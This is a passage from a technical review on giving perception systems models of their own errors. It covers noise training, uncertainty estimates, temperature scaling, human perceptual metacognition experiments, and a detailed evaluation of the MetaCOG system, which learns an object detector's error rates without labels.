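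Accuracy and robustness did not always improve together. On MMStar, a broader test of visual reasoning, the method made the stronger Qwen-2.5-VL model slightly more accurate on both clean and heavily blurred pictures. But the blur lowered its accuracy by 19.8 points with the method and 19.3 without it, so by that measure the method did not make it more robust.

During training, the model also receives a signal showing how much noise each corrupted patch contains. This signal describes the quality of a representation, and leaving it out lowered benchmark scores by up to about two points. But the training program supplies it, and both the signal and the noise are gone once training ends. The finished model handles pictures better but has no record of the errors it tends to make.

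In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tailored noise to a particular kind of image alteration, such as motion blur. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and measured how altering the pictures changed the activations in one early layer, including which units changed together. They then added random noise with the same pattern to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. The noise is largest in the directions in which blur pushes the activations, so the later layers learn to ignore those directions.

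Under fairly strong motion blur, this network was right 64% of the time, compared with 30% for a network without noise. Noise of the same overall strength but without the pattern gave 29%, so the improvement came from the pattern. The method also raised accuracy on rotated pictures from 28% to 63%, but it didn't help with pictures stretched like rubber. Noise fitted to one natural alteration mostly gave little or no protection against others. Against one kind of deliberate attack, the noise gave 57% accuracy, while training on attacked pictures gave 74%. Stronger noise made the network less accurate on clean pictures.

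The noise pattern describes how blur disturbs the network, so it looks a little like a self-model. But the network adds noise from the same distribution to every picture, and never uses the pattern to judge whether a particular picture is blurred. The engineer also has to know about the fault in advance and have matching clean and altered pictures, which is hard to do when the problem is an unexpected object such as a coat stand.

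Training with noise can also make a network more robust to damage to its own weights. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) randomly disturbed a network's weights, as low-power analogue chips would. At the highest level of disturbance they tested, a normally trained network classified 47.1% of pictures correctly. Training with disturbances of the same size raised this to 59.4%, and training with slightly larger ones raised it to 61.4%. With undisturbed weights, the last network was about two percentage points less accurate than the normally trained one.

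### Uncertainty estimates and recalibrated scores

A network can give better warning of its mistakes without making fewer of them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) surveys the main ways to do this. A *Bayesian neural network* replaces each weight with a probability distribution, but *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes such networks as slow to train and difficult to scale. One approximation that needs less computation, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs the network several times with random units switched off. Another is an *ensemble* of networks with different random starting points. In both, the spread of the answers measures the uncertainty. An *evidential network* runs only once, and its outputs also indicate how much evidence it has for each answer.

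These methods can require extra computation and still give unreliable uncertainty estimates. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that a five-member ensemble takes five times as much computation as a single network, both in training and in use. In the same paper, an evidential network gave ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but on some datasets they contained it only 41% to 81% of the time. These results are for molecules and may not hold for vision. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that ensembles alone didn't reliably correct confidence scores on corrupted images.

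Disagreement within an ensemble is also only a proxy for error. Three networks trained on the same pictures may all mistake the coat stand for an umbrella, so the robot gets no warning. A self-model built from a record of actual mistakes could warn it. But an ensemble may disagree about an unfamiliar object that isn't in that record. In a simulated depth-estimation test by Rabiee and Biswas, neither an ensemble nor a separate error predictor was better on every measure.

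A system can have both kinds of uncertainty, and Berke and colleagues point out that people do. Someone who takes off their glasses sees a blurry world, so the uncertainty is in the percept. A mirage can look sharp, and people doubt it because of what they know about their own vision.

Recalibration is much cheaper. The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides a network's raw scores z by a single number T before turning them into probabilities:

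p = softmax(z/T)

A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence in its top answer, and a T below 1 raises it. The engineer chooses T to fit some labelled examples. The order of the answers never changes, so the network still classifies the coat stand as an umbrella, though its confidence is better calibrated.

Recalibrating a classifier's confidence by temperature scaling works well until conditions change. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in several image classifiers. On ordinary pictures, temperature scaling cut the gap for one network, ConvNeXt, from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6. On the most severely corrupted pictures, it widened the gap for another network, EVA, by 3.4 points. The likely reason is that these recent networks are underconfident on ordinary pictures, so recalibration raises their confidence.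 Corruption then lowers their accuracy, and the extra confidence is no longer justified.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction depend on the input. The method records a 3D object detector's internal features for objects it detected correctly in training, and learns which features are common. When the features behind a new detection are unusual, it changes the temperature for that detection. It outperformed standard recalibration in both normal and shifted conditions, for a camera-based detector and for one based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The method is close to a self-model with internal access, and an engineer who sees only the detector's outputs could not use it.

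In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results. They compared calibration methods on eight tasks and found that recent ones designed for shift weren't necessarily much better than simple ones. Improving calibration under shift also often made it worse in normal conditions, which may not suit an engineer who expects dusk only occasionally.

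### Is a self-model just better perception?

A sceptic could treat the detector and the self-model as a single perceptual system, since together they turn images into beliefs about the room. One large network, given the same frames and camera positions and enough training, could learn to discount umbrella reports in its own weights. The "self-model" would then be a name for some of the later stages of perception.

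The objection is especially strong against an introspection function. Suppose the function takes the image as input and predicts whether the detector's yes-or-no answer about an umbrella is wrong. The robot can reverse the answer whenever the function predicts an error. Its accuracy about umbrellas will then equal the function's accuracy about errors, so a function that predicts errors with 95% accuracy amounts to a 95% accurate umbrella detector.

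The objection is correct about what a system can compute, since a single network given the same inputs could in principle reproduce anything that a detector and a self-model do together. The case for keeping them separate has to rest on practical matters, such as how much data each design needs and who can modify each part.

One possible difference is that a self-model can learn from signals that a detector usually doesn't use. A detector usually learns from labelled pictures, while a self-model can learn from disagreements between viewpoints or sensors as a robot works. Rabiee and Biswas suggest giving expensive lidar to a few robots in a fleet and using it to find the errors that the cheaper cameras make on all of them. Learning an error rate also takes little data. If a detector falsely reports an umbrella in 30% of scenes without one, about 100 such scenes are enough to estimate that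 rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points, provided the scenes are independent. But the same signals can also improve perception directly. The lidar readings could train the cameras' depth software, and Berke and colleagues made a detector more accurate than MetaCOG itself by retraining it on MetaCOG's inferences. A self-model is therefore only one way to use such signals, but it needs little data, which is particularly useful when the signals are scarce.

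The reply from frozen components is more convincing. A company may buy a detector without getting access to its weights, and some perception software, such as a geometric algorithm for stereo depth, has no learned weights to retrain. End-to-end training is then impossible, at least without replacing the component. Even then, a self-model isn't the only option, because the engineer could clean up the images before they reach the detector. Turgeman and Tirer expect such cleaning to help a classifier when it makes the images more like its training images. The reply also stops applying once someone gains access to the weights.

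People can also inspect some self-models. MetaCOG keeps separate error rates for each type of object, so an engineer can look up the rates for umbrellas and decide whether to collect more pictures of objects the detector might mistake for them, such as coat stands. A large network might contain the same knowledge in a form nobody could find. But the readable rates can be wrong. For the detector DETR, MetaCOG estimated 0.25 hallucinated umbrellas per frame when the true figure was 0.79. An introspection function is usually a neural network itself, so it has no such list of rates. Rabiee and Biswas had to group its internal features to discover that one depth algorithm struggled mostly with reflections, glare and the dark strips at the bottom of walls. This reply therefore works for simple self-models but much less well for learned error predictors.

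Finally, experimenters can test whether the contents of a self-model matter by keeping its structure and removing what it has learned. Berke and colleagues did this with a lesioned version of MetaCOG, which still reasons about objects in three dimensions but uses fixed error rates instead of learned ones. With the Faster R-CNN detector, the full version had an accuracy score of 0.76, the detector alone 0.69 and the lesioned version 0.58, so the extra structure reduced accuracy without the right error rates. With the DETR detector, the full and lesioned versions scored 0.32 and 0.31, apparently because the fixed rates happened to be about right.

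This control rules out that MetaCOG's gain with Faster R-CNN came only from its extra components. But the sceptic can accept that knowing error rates is useful and still doubt that using that knowledge requires a separate self-model. Testing this would mean training a single network on the same videos and camera positions, with similar computing power, and seeing whether it did as well. Until someone does this, the frozen detector remains the best argument for a separate self-model.

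### Which response to choose

The choice depends mostly on where the information gets lost. If the image is nearly black, no software can recover the umbrella, and the robot needs a better sensor or a light. If a person could easily tell the umbrella from the coat stand in the same image, the detector isn't using all the information it has, and retraining is the best fix for anyone who has suitable pictures and access to the weights. Retraining also helps on the first frame, when a self-model has no other views to draw on.

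Recalibration is enough when the detector's answers are acceptable but its confidence scores are misleading, and conditions are stable. An ensemble is worth using when the main worry is unfamiliar input and the engineer can train and run several networks. A separate self-model should do best when the detector is frozen, its mistakes follow a pattern and the robot gets repeated views or has a second sensor. It is also useful when the pattern varies between homes, because each robot can learn its own error rates while they all share one detector.

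Better perception does not remove the need for uncertainty estimates. Rabiee and Biswas point out that some uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, such as a shadowed part of a scene, and that better perception software can't reduce it. A planner still needs an estimate of how reliable its input is, although a very good detector might provide that in its own confidence scores.

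The responses also work well together. A robot could use a self-model to decide when to switch on a power-hungry depth sensor, or feed an ensemble's disagreement into the self-model. The main danger is that the self-model becomes outdated when the perception system changes. Suppose the detector has a hit rate of 0.9, and retraining cuts its false-alarm rate from 0.3 to 0.03. A report of an umbrella should now multiply the odds that one is there by 30, but a robot with the old self-model will still multiply them by 3 and ignore many umbrellas that the improved detector correctly reports. Rabiee and Biswas therefore retrain the introspection function whenever the perception software changes, though they expect fine-tuning the old one to be enough after a small update.

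## Do people correct what they see with a model of how they see?

People can correct their judgments about what they see, but there is little evidence that this changes what they see. A driver on a hot day may know that the road ahead is dry, but the mirage still looks like water. Berke and colleagues say this ability to question one's own vision inspired MetaCOG.

The human case supports building self-models into artificial systems only if people have a model of their own perception and that model makes their judgments about what they see more accurate. Most experiments bear on whether people have such a model and do not test whether it improves accuracy.

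### Seeing one thing and believing another

The most direct evidence comes from a motion illusion. After someone watches a spiral rotate counterclockwise, a still spiral seems to rotate clockwise. Mihali, Broeker and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion*, ran two experiments with 22 people each. On each trial, participants watched a rotating spiral for three seconds and then a test spiral, which turned in either direction at various speeds. In some blocks they reported which way they saw the test spiral turn, and in others which way they believed it was really turning. They received no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

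When people reported what they saw, the illusion biased their answers, so a spiral had to turn counterclockwise to look still. When they reported what they believed about the same spirals, the bias mostly disappeared or reversed. In the second experiment, which used an eye tracker to stop people from looking away, they tended to overcorrect. Mihali and colleagues suspect that people expected a stronger effect than they got because the training had demonstrated the illusion with longer exposures. A self-model that misjudges the size of a distortion can introduce a new error when it is used to correct the old one.

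People could also give the corrected answers without knowing anything about their own perception, by following a rule such as "when unsure, say counterclockwise". Mihali and colleagues used confidence to tell the two strategies apart. Their model of the illusion amounts to

internal reading = true speed + offset from the illusion + noise

Someone who knows about the offset can allow for it before judging. This changes which spirals are hard to judge, so the point of lowest confidence should shift with the answers. Someone who instead uses a rule to adjust their answers will still find the same spirals hard to judge. In both experiments, confidence and response times shifted with the answers. In a pilot experiment where people did follow such a rule, only the answers shifted.

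So people can use knowledge of a distortion in their own perception to form more accurate beliefs. But participants said they still experienced the illusion, which means their vision hadn't improved. The experimenters had also explained and demonstrated the illusion beforehand, so the result doesn't show that people work out such corrections for themselves.

Even people who know about a bias don't always correct for it. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked 102 people, and then another 111, to detect faint stripes in visual noise while imagining the same stripes, perpendicular stripes or nothing. Imagining the same stripes made participants more likely to report stripes, but no better at telling stripes from noise. If they had allowed for this bias, they would have been less confident when they reported stripes. Instead,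 their confidence followed the bias, and in the second experiment they were more confident.

Yet when the experimenters asked afterwards, people knew roughly what had happened. On a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant "much more likely to report stripes", their average answer was 68. Those who believed the effect was larger did not show a measurably larger one. Their knowledge was like an error record that a robot keeps but doesn't use when judging a new detection. The instructions may explain part of the difference from the spiral experiment. Mihali and colleagues explicitly asked for beliefs, whereas Dijkstra and colleagues asked whether stripes were on the screen, which people could take as a question about what they saw.

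### Current uncertainty and usual uncertainty

Peters and Azimi Asrari hypothesize that confidence combines the brain's current estimate of its uncertainty with a learned expectation. An experimenter can find the expectation by keeping the signal the same and changing what people expect.

In *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* (Olawole-Scott and Yon, 2023), participants judged which way clouds of dots were moving. Some of the dots in each cloud drifted together to the left or right, and the rest moved randomly. In one colour, usually 52% of the dots drifted together, which made the task easy, while in another usually only 4% did. Nobody told participants what the colours meant, but they had 160 trials to learn it. After that, half of the trials secretly used a medium signal, with 28% of the dots drifting together whichever colour they were.

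In the first experiment, 34 people were confident in 71% of their judgments of medium clouds when the colour suggested a strong signal, and in 64% when it suggested a weak one. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, with 34 new people and a weaker medium signal, they were confident in 46% and 42% of judgments, again with no significant difference in accuracy. In a third, 62 people rated how clear the medium clouds looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings averaged 0.60 and 0.58, a small but real effect.

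Olawole-Scott and Yon explain these results with a weighted average:

inferred strength = w × expected strength + (1 − w) × current evidence

If w is 0.25, someone who expects 52% and sees 28% will infer a strength of 34%, while someone who expects 4% and also sees 28% will infer 22%. The model reproduced the difference in clarity ratings, and its estimates of w tended to be highest for the people with the largest differences.

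The experiment shows that learned expectations affect confidence, but not that they make it more accurate. In the medium trials they could only mislead, because the experimenters had broken the link between colour and signal. If the link had held, the same expectations would usually have made confidence more accurate. It is also unclear whether the expectations are about perception. The share of dots that drift together is a fact about the screen, so participants may have learned that blue clouds are orderly, and not that their own view of blue clouds is reliable. To test this, experimenters would need to pair the colours with several unrelated causes of poor vision, such as blur and brief exposure, and see whether the expectation carried over from one to another.

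Wrong expectations about the noise in their own vision could explain why people are sometimes overconfident about what they see out of the corner of the eye. Winter and Peters (2021), in *Variance misperception under skewed empirical noise statistics explains overconfidence*, assume that noise in central vision varies symmetrically around its average, whereas noise in peripheral vision is skewed, with occasional very high values. They simulated five ways a visual system might estimate its own noise. The models that did this less than optimally were overconfident about the periphery, but only those that used expectations about peripheral noise incorrectly became more overconfident as attention to the periphery fell, as people seem to.

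These were simulations with no human participants. In experiments, people are not always overconfident about their peripheral vision. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, found that people trusted it too little when judging the tilt of striped patterns. Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, found that people trusted it too much when recognising a scene as a desert, beach, mountain or forest. Li and Landy (2025), in *Visual confidence accurately tracks increased internal noise in peripheral vision*, reported that people's confidence correctly reflected the extra noise. A single mistaken expectation about peripheral noise can't explain all three results. Either people have different expectations for different tasks, or something else causes the biases.

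### Signal strength and source

A higher-order state could represent things other than uncertainty. Peters and Azimi Asrari compare two theories of what it represents. In *higher-order state space theory*, a monitoring mechanism estimates the strength of a first-order representation, and possibly its reliability, and the content becomes conscious if the estimate passes a threshold. In *perceptual reality monitoring*, the mechanism also estimates whether the representation came from the outside world or from the brain itself, as mental images do. If it wrongly marks internal noise as real, the person hallucinates.

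A vividly imagined umbrella and a real one in dim light might produce equally strong signals. A state that recorded only strength couldn't distinguish them, but one that also recorded the source could. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) discusses a later study by Dijkstra and others, in which deciding whether something was real or imagined depended on signals in the fusiform gyrus, a brain region involved in recognising objects, and on higher regions that monitor those signals. This doesn't settle which theory is right, because Dijkstra and colleagues note that imagery usually activates the visual system much more weakly than perception does, so the brain might judge the source from strength alone.

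The engineering proposal does not depend on either of these theories of consciousness. Knowing a signal's strength and source would also not be enough for a driver to reject a mirage, because the percept of water is strong and comes from light that enters the eye. To disbelieve it, the driver needs to know when strong signals from outside are misleading, which is closer to a record of error rates.

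### Learning how reliable one is

People can get better at judging their own reliability. In *Improving Meta-Cognition with Practice*, Raj G P, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2024) had 38 people each make 3,000 judgments about ambiguous images, such as which way a pattern tilted, and report their confidence. The researchers fitted a model in which confidence depends on a person's noisy estimate of their own perceptual uncertainty. This noise fell for 27 of the 38 people, and the median change was an 83% drop. The result shows that confidence judgments improved, but not that people judged more of the images correctly.

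The improvement seems to depend on feedback. Boundy-Singer, Raj G P and colleagues (2024) describe the work more fully in *Improving metacognitive ability with practice*, which covers six experiments and 46 people. People who reported high confidence earned more if their answer was correct and were penalised if it was wrong. In three versions of the tilt task, the experimenters changed only how often people saw their earnings.

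| When people saw their earnings | Median change in the noise of their self-estimates |
|---|---|
| After every trial | −4.90 |
| After every 50 trials | −1.19 |
| Never | −0.11 (not significant) |

Only eight people never saw their earnings, so the study could have missed a modest improvement without feedback. The finding also depends on the model, because a standard measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy showed no significant change. But Boundy-Singer and colleagues found that this measure also missed improvements they had built into simulated data. If feedback is necessary, these people were learning in an easier way than MetaCOG, which gets no feedback.

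Judging their own accuracy better might still help people indirectly. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite studies in which people whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely also tended to learn faster. This is a correlation, though, and some people may simply be good at both.

In *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance*, Azimi Asrari and Peters (2025) looked for learned expectations of uncertainty in brain activity, using existing scans of 45 people from three neurofeedback studies. In these studies, each participant tries to make a disc on a screen as large as possible. The disc grows as their brain activity gets closer to a target pattern, but nobody tells them what the target is. Azimi Asrari and Peters suggest that people succeed by learning how noisy their own representations are and then reducing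 that noise.

They tested this idea with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step and are best known for generating images. For each person, they trained one model through trial and error to remove noise from brain patterns and to earn the same reward as the person. They trained a control model with the same architecture to maximise the reward directly. Both fitted the brain patterns about equally well, but the rewards that the trial-and-error models earned accounted for 73% to 78% of the differences between people's rewards, compared with 8% to 32% for the control models.

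This is weak evidence that people represent their own uncertainty. The noise estimates are inside the diffusion models, and nobody has measured them in the participants' brains. The control models lacked both the trial-and-error learning and the training to remove noise, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. People might have learned which mental strategies made the disc grow without representing noise. The task was to produce a pattern of brain activity, so it did not test whether anyone perceived the world more accurately.

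### How people might discover their own illusions

None of these experiments shows how people could learn about their perceptual errors without a teacher. Berke and Jara-Ettinger offer an explanation in *Core knowledge, visual illusions, and the discovery of the self*. They start from the theory that humans are born with basic expectations about the world, including object permanence. A mirage violates these expectations because the water recedes and then disappears as a driver approaches, so the driver can conclude that the percept is wrong. From enough such cases, people could learn more general facts, such as that their vision is less reliable at a distance or without their glasses.

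The paper is a short commentary on a book about infants and reports no experiments. Berke and Jara-Ettinger say that this kind of learning also needs a capacity to represent one's own mental processes and an algorithm that compares experience with the basic expectations. They cite MetaCOG as proof that such an algorithm is possible. MetaCOG's success shows that a machine can learn in this way, but it can't be evidence that people do, because human insight inspired MetaCOG.

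In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues report that people who lose sight in half of their visual field are very often unaware of it. Objects must constantly disappear into the blind half, which should violate the expectation that objects persist. Either these people don't register the violations, or they don't attribute them to their own vision. The spiral task could test the proposal more directly if experimenters left out the explanation of the illusion, let people move around or stop the spiral to check what it was doing, and measured whether their beliefs became more accurate while the illusion stayed the same.

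## Can a vision system learn its own error rates without being told the truth?

A vision system can learn its own error rates without labels, at least in simulated rooms, and use them to correct some of its mistakes. Berke and colleagues' MetaCOG (final version published in 2024) does this using basic expectations about objects. Berke and Jara-Ettinger think people may use the same kind of expectations to discover their own illusions.

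MetaCOG uses the output of a frozen detector to infer which objects are in the room and how often the detector hallucinates or misses each kind. Its predecessor, MetaGen, used lists of objects without positions. When Berke and colleagues held the error rates in MetaGen constant instead of letting it learn them, it lost nearly all of its advantage over the majority rule.

### How MetaCOG works

A detection in a single picture gives only an object's direction. If the detector reports an umbrella near the left edge, the umbrella could be anywhere along a line from the camera. MetaCOG also receives the camera's position and direction for every picture, so it can compare the lines from different viewpoints. Lines from a real, stationary umbrella roughly meet at one point, and lines from random hallucinations usually don't. The camera's position and direction also determine which objects should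 be in view, so MetaCOG doesn't count a miss when the camera faces away from the umbrella.

MetaCOG assumes object permanence and that two objects can't occupy the same place. It also assumes that a room probably contains few objects, which favours explanations that don't include an object for every stray detection.

It describes the detector with two numbers for each category of object. The number of hallucinated umbrellas in a frame follows a Poisson distribution, which suits events that happen independently at a steady average rate λ:

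P(n hallucinations) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

A detector can also report one real umbrella twice, for example by treating the handle as a second object. MetaCOG therefore uses a geometric distribution for the number of times the detector reports an object that is in view:

P(k reports) = (1 − p) × pᵏ

The miss rate is the probability of no reports, which is 1 − p.

Before the first room, MetaCOG has a Gamma prior for each hallucination rate, with a mean of one per frame, and a Beta prior for each miss rate, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then has to find the combination of rooms and error rates that best explains the detections. There are far too many combinations to check, so it uses a *particle filter*, which keeps a limited number of guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Each of its 100 guesses includes the objects, their positions and the detector's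 error rates. For each room, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the detector on every picture and keep the label and centre point of its five most confident detections.
2. For each guess, calculate how probable those detections would be if the guess were true.
3. Revise each guess 200 times by trying to add, remove or move an object and to adjust the error rates. Changes that explain the detections better are more likely to stay.
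4. Match each detection to the nearest guessed object of the same category, up to 200 pixels away. Count the leftover detections as hallucinations and the leftover objects as misses.
5. Use these counts to update the expected error rates for the next room.

With the standard update for this Gamma prior, H hallucinations in n frames give an expected rate of (1 + H)/(1 + n). If the first room had 20 frames and one hallucinated umbrella, the expected rate for umbrellas would drop from 1 to about 0.1, so a few rooms can outweigh the starting assumptions. MetaCOG also allows the rates to change somewhat between rooms, because a detector may do better in some than in others.

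After the last room, MetaCOG averages the error rates across its guesses, giving more weight to the better ones. It can then use these rates to interpret new rooms or reinterpret earlier ones.

### Tests with three detectors

Berke and colleagues created 100 scenes in a virtual room. Each contained up to three objects, chosen from potted plants, chairs, bowls, televisions and umbrellas. A simulated camera circled the room and took 20 pictures of each scene. MetaCOG learned the error rates from 50 scenes and applied them to the other 50, without labels for either half.

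The experimenters tried it with RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and DETR, three detectors that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs. Across all three, the learned error rates correlated with the true ones at 0.878. The average squared error of the estimates fell by 96% over the 50 scenes, almost all of it in the first 20.

To measure accuracy, the experimenters divided the number of correct detections by the sum of correct detections, false detections and missed objects. If a picture shows a chair and a plant, and the system reports a chair, a plant and an umbrella, it scores 2/3. A detection counts as correct if its centre point falls inside the box around a real object of that category. The experimenters did not use mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, because it requires boxes and MetaCOG produces only points.

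The table shows the results on the 50 test scenes. The lesioned version of MetaCOG keeps its error rates at the averages of the starting priors.

| Detector | Detector alone | Lesioned MetaCOG | Full MetaCOG | Gain from structure with fixed rates | Further gain from learning the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 | −0.11 | +0.18 |
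| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | +0.15 | +0.01 |

MetaCOG improved on all three detectors. The gain is clearest for RetinaNet and DETR. For Faster R-CNN, the best of the three on this measure, the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.71 to 0.82 with MetaCOG and 0.64 to 0.74 without).

DETR's accuracy doubled, but from a misleadingly low starting point. DETR had the highest mean average precision of the three detectors on these scenes, at 49.2, compared with 41.1 for Faster R-CNN and 36.3 for RetinaNet. It scored only 0.16 on the experimenters' measure because it outputs many low-confidence detections, and they kept the top five in each frame regardless of confidence. With one object in view and five detections, the score can't be higher than 0.2.

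Engineers normally remove such detections by setting a minimum confidence. Berke and colleagues didn't do this because choosing the minimum usually takes labelled pictures, and their method is meant to work without them. That is a fair reason, but someone with even a few labelled pictures could probably have improved DETR's score with much less effort. MetaCOG uses the confidence scores only to pick the top five detections. Among those five, it treats an umbrella detected with 0.9 confidence and one detected with 0.2 confidence as equally good evidence.

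### What the lesioned version shows

With RetinaNet as the detector, the lesioned version, which combined many views into one 3D room without learning the error rates, did barely better than the detector alone. Nearly all of the full version's gain therefore came from learning the error rates.

With Faster R-CNN, the fixed error rates did harm because they were far too high. The lesioned version assumed that the detector hallucinates one object of every category in every frame and misses half the objects in view. Faster R-CNN actually hallucinated fewer than 0.05 objects per frame in every category.

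MetaCOG's formulas show how much this matters. Suppose a frame contains exactly one umbrella report, whose position we ignore. With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the probability of exactly one report is 0.37 if there is no umbrella and 0.28 if one is in view. The report multiplies the odds of an umbrella by 0.75, making it slight evidence against one. With λ = 0.05 and the same p, it multiplies the odds by 5.5. The lesioned version can still accept an umbrella if reports from many viewpoints point to the same spot, but it rejects many real objects that the detector correctly reported.

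Learning the rates added almost nothing for DETR because the fixed rates happened to suit it. DETR missed about half of the objects in most categories. The full version underestimated how often DETR hallucinated umbrellas, by enough that the fixed rate was closer to the truth. In the 50 scenes used for learning, the lesioned version scored slightly higher than the full one (0.36 against 0.32). DETR's gain therefore came from the 3D room and from assuming that any detection could be wrong.

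Learning the error rates also helped more with identifying the objects in the room than with locating them. With Faster R-CNN, the full version scored 0.66 for identifying the contents of a whole test scene, and the lesioned version scored 0.49. But for objects that both versions found, the two versions' average position errors were almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.31 units in a room of about 12 by 8 units.

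The lesioned version controls well for structure but poorly for prior knowledge. An engineer who had to fix the rates in advance wouldn't assume one hallucination per category per frame for a modern detector. They could measure the rates on the labelled photographs used to develop it. Berke and colleagues didn't test rates measured this way, so their results with RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN show that learned rates beat a poor guess, but not how much they would improve on a sensible one.

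### Tests with simulated detectors

Three detectors are too few to show how MetaCOG's benefit depends on the quality of its input, so in a second experiment Berke and colleagues simulated 40,000 detectors with different error rates. Each detector processed 75 scenes of 5 to 15 frames each. They used a simpler version of MetaCOG without positions or camera movements, so the task was only to decide which of five kinds of object were present.

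This version of MetaCOG learned the error rates to within about four percentage points. As it learned, its accuracy rose from 88.8% at the start to 93.8% after all 75 scenes, overtaking the lesioned version, which used reasonable fixed rates and averaged 91.2%.

Knowing its error rates helped the system most when its detector was bad but still provided some information. Berke and colleagues measured the detector's faultiness as the share of its present-or-absent judgments that were wrong. Below about 0.12, both versions were nearly perfect, so there was little to gain. The full version did better from 0.12 to 0.5, the point at which a detector is no better than a coin toss, and its lead peaked at about 22 percentage points when faultiness was 0.42.

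The lesioned version is a fairer control here, because its fixed rates are the true average across the simulated detectors. The average benefit of learning over this control was only 2.6 percentage points, partly because most of the detectors were fairly good.

The simulation also suited MetaCOG unusually well. Errors were independent from frame to frame, as MetaCOG assumes, and the experimenters drew the detectors' error rates from the same distribution that MetaCOG used as its prior. The experiment shows that the method works across a wide range of error rates when its assumptions hold. It can't show how well the method handles errors that persist across frames, such as when a coat stand looks like an umbrella in every frame.

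In the experiments with real detectors, Berke and colleagues checked the assumptions that the detectors' hallucinations followed a Poisson distribution and that the numbers of reports per object followed a geometric one. Statistical tests rejected the Poisson form for all three detectors and the geometric form for all 15 combinations of detector and category.

The geometric form is an especially odd choice for a good detector. At a miss rate of 10%, this form implies that the detector reports each visible object nine times per frame on average, and exactly once only 9% of the time. MetaCOG still improved accuracy, so a self-model can be useful even when it describes the errors crudely.

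### Retraining the detector on MetaCOG's conclusions

MetaCOG's conclusions can also serve as training data for the detector. Once it has worked out that there is a chair in a certain place, it can project that chair back into each picture and label it, including in pictures where the detector missed it. Berke and colleagues did this with Faster R-CNN:

1. They ran MetaCOG on the 50 learning scenes, which contain 1,000 pictures.
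2. They drew a box of 50 by 50 pixels around each projected object and treated these boxes as the right answers.
3. They fine-tuned Faster R-CNN on the labelled pictures, which means that they continued its training from its existing weights.
4. They ran MetaCOG again on the output of the improved detector.

On the test scenes, fine-tuning raised the detector's own score from 0.69 to 0.81, higher than the 0.76 scored by the system that produced its labels. Adding MetaCOG to the fine-tuned detector raised the score to 0.85.

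A student can outperform its teacher in this way if the teacher's mistakes vary from scene to scene. If MetaCOG misses a plant in one scene but labels similar plants correctly in others, the detector can still learn what plants look like. But if MetaCOG accepts the same false umbrella detection every time, fine-tuning will teach the detector to make that mistake more confidently.

Berke and colleagues present this as a like-for-like comparison because the detector has the same size and input before and after fine-tuning. This rules out extra machinery at run time as the cause of the improvement. But the detector was also fine-tuned on images of the test environment. The simulator used a single 3D model for each category, so every chair in the test scenes had already appeared in the fine-tuning images, in the same room. The score might have risen much less in a different room with different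 chairs.

The accuracy measure also checks only the centres of the boxes. Every training box was the same size, whether it surrounded a bowl or a television, so the fine-tuned detector may have become worse at judging the size of objects, which a robot would need to know to pick them up.

The experiment also does not show that learned error rates are necessary for this kind of retraining. *SEAL* (2021) describes a robot that explores a building, combines its detections in a 3D map, discards very small objects and projects the remaining labels back into its pictures to fine-tune its vision. *Self-improving object detection via disagreement reconciliation* (2023) uses a similar map and settles conflicts by giving each small cube of space the label with the highest score. Both methods get their training labels from consistency in 3D, without modelling how often the detector is wrong about each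 kind of object.

Berke and colleagues could have isolated what the self-model contributes by fine-tuning a second copy of Faster R-CNN on the lesioned version's conclusions. That version scored only 0.58 with this detector, so its labels would probably have been worse. A comparison with *SEAL*'s method would be harder to predict and more informative.

After fine-tuning, a robot could switch MetaCOG off and still keep most of the benefit, since the detector alone went from 0.69 to 0.81. In that case, the self-model is a way to improve perception, and the robot doesn't need it while it works. Keeping MetaCOG on added another 0.04, although the confidence intervals overlap (0.78 to 0.84 without it and 0.82 to 0.87 with it).

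### Harder rooms and moving objects

MetaCOG's advantage over the detector shrank when the scenes were harder. Berke and colleagues created a second dataset with five rooms that differed in size, flooring and windows, and put up to six objects in each scene. They tested only Faster R-CNN and let MetaCOG revise each guess 1,000 times instead of 200.

| | Test accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
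| Faster R-CNN alone | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.63 |
| Lesioned MetaCOG | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.53 |
| Full MetaCOG | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

Learning the error rates still helped a lot compared with fixing them at poor values. But the full system was only 0.03 better than the detector without a self-model, and the intervals overlap so much that the true difference could easily be zero. This is the most realistic test in the paper, and it gives little reason to add MetaCOG to a reasonably good detector.

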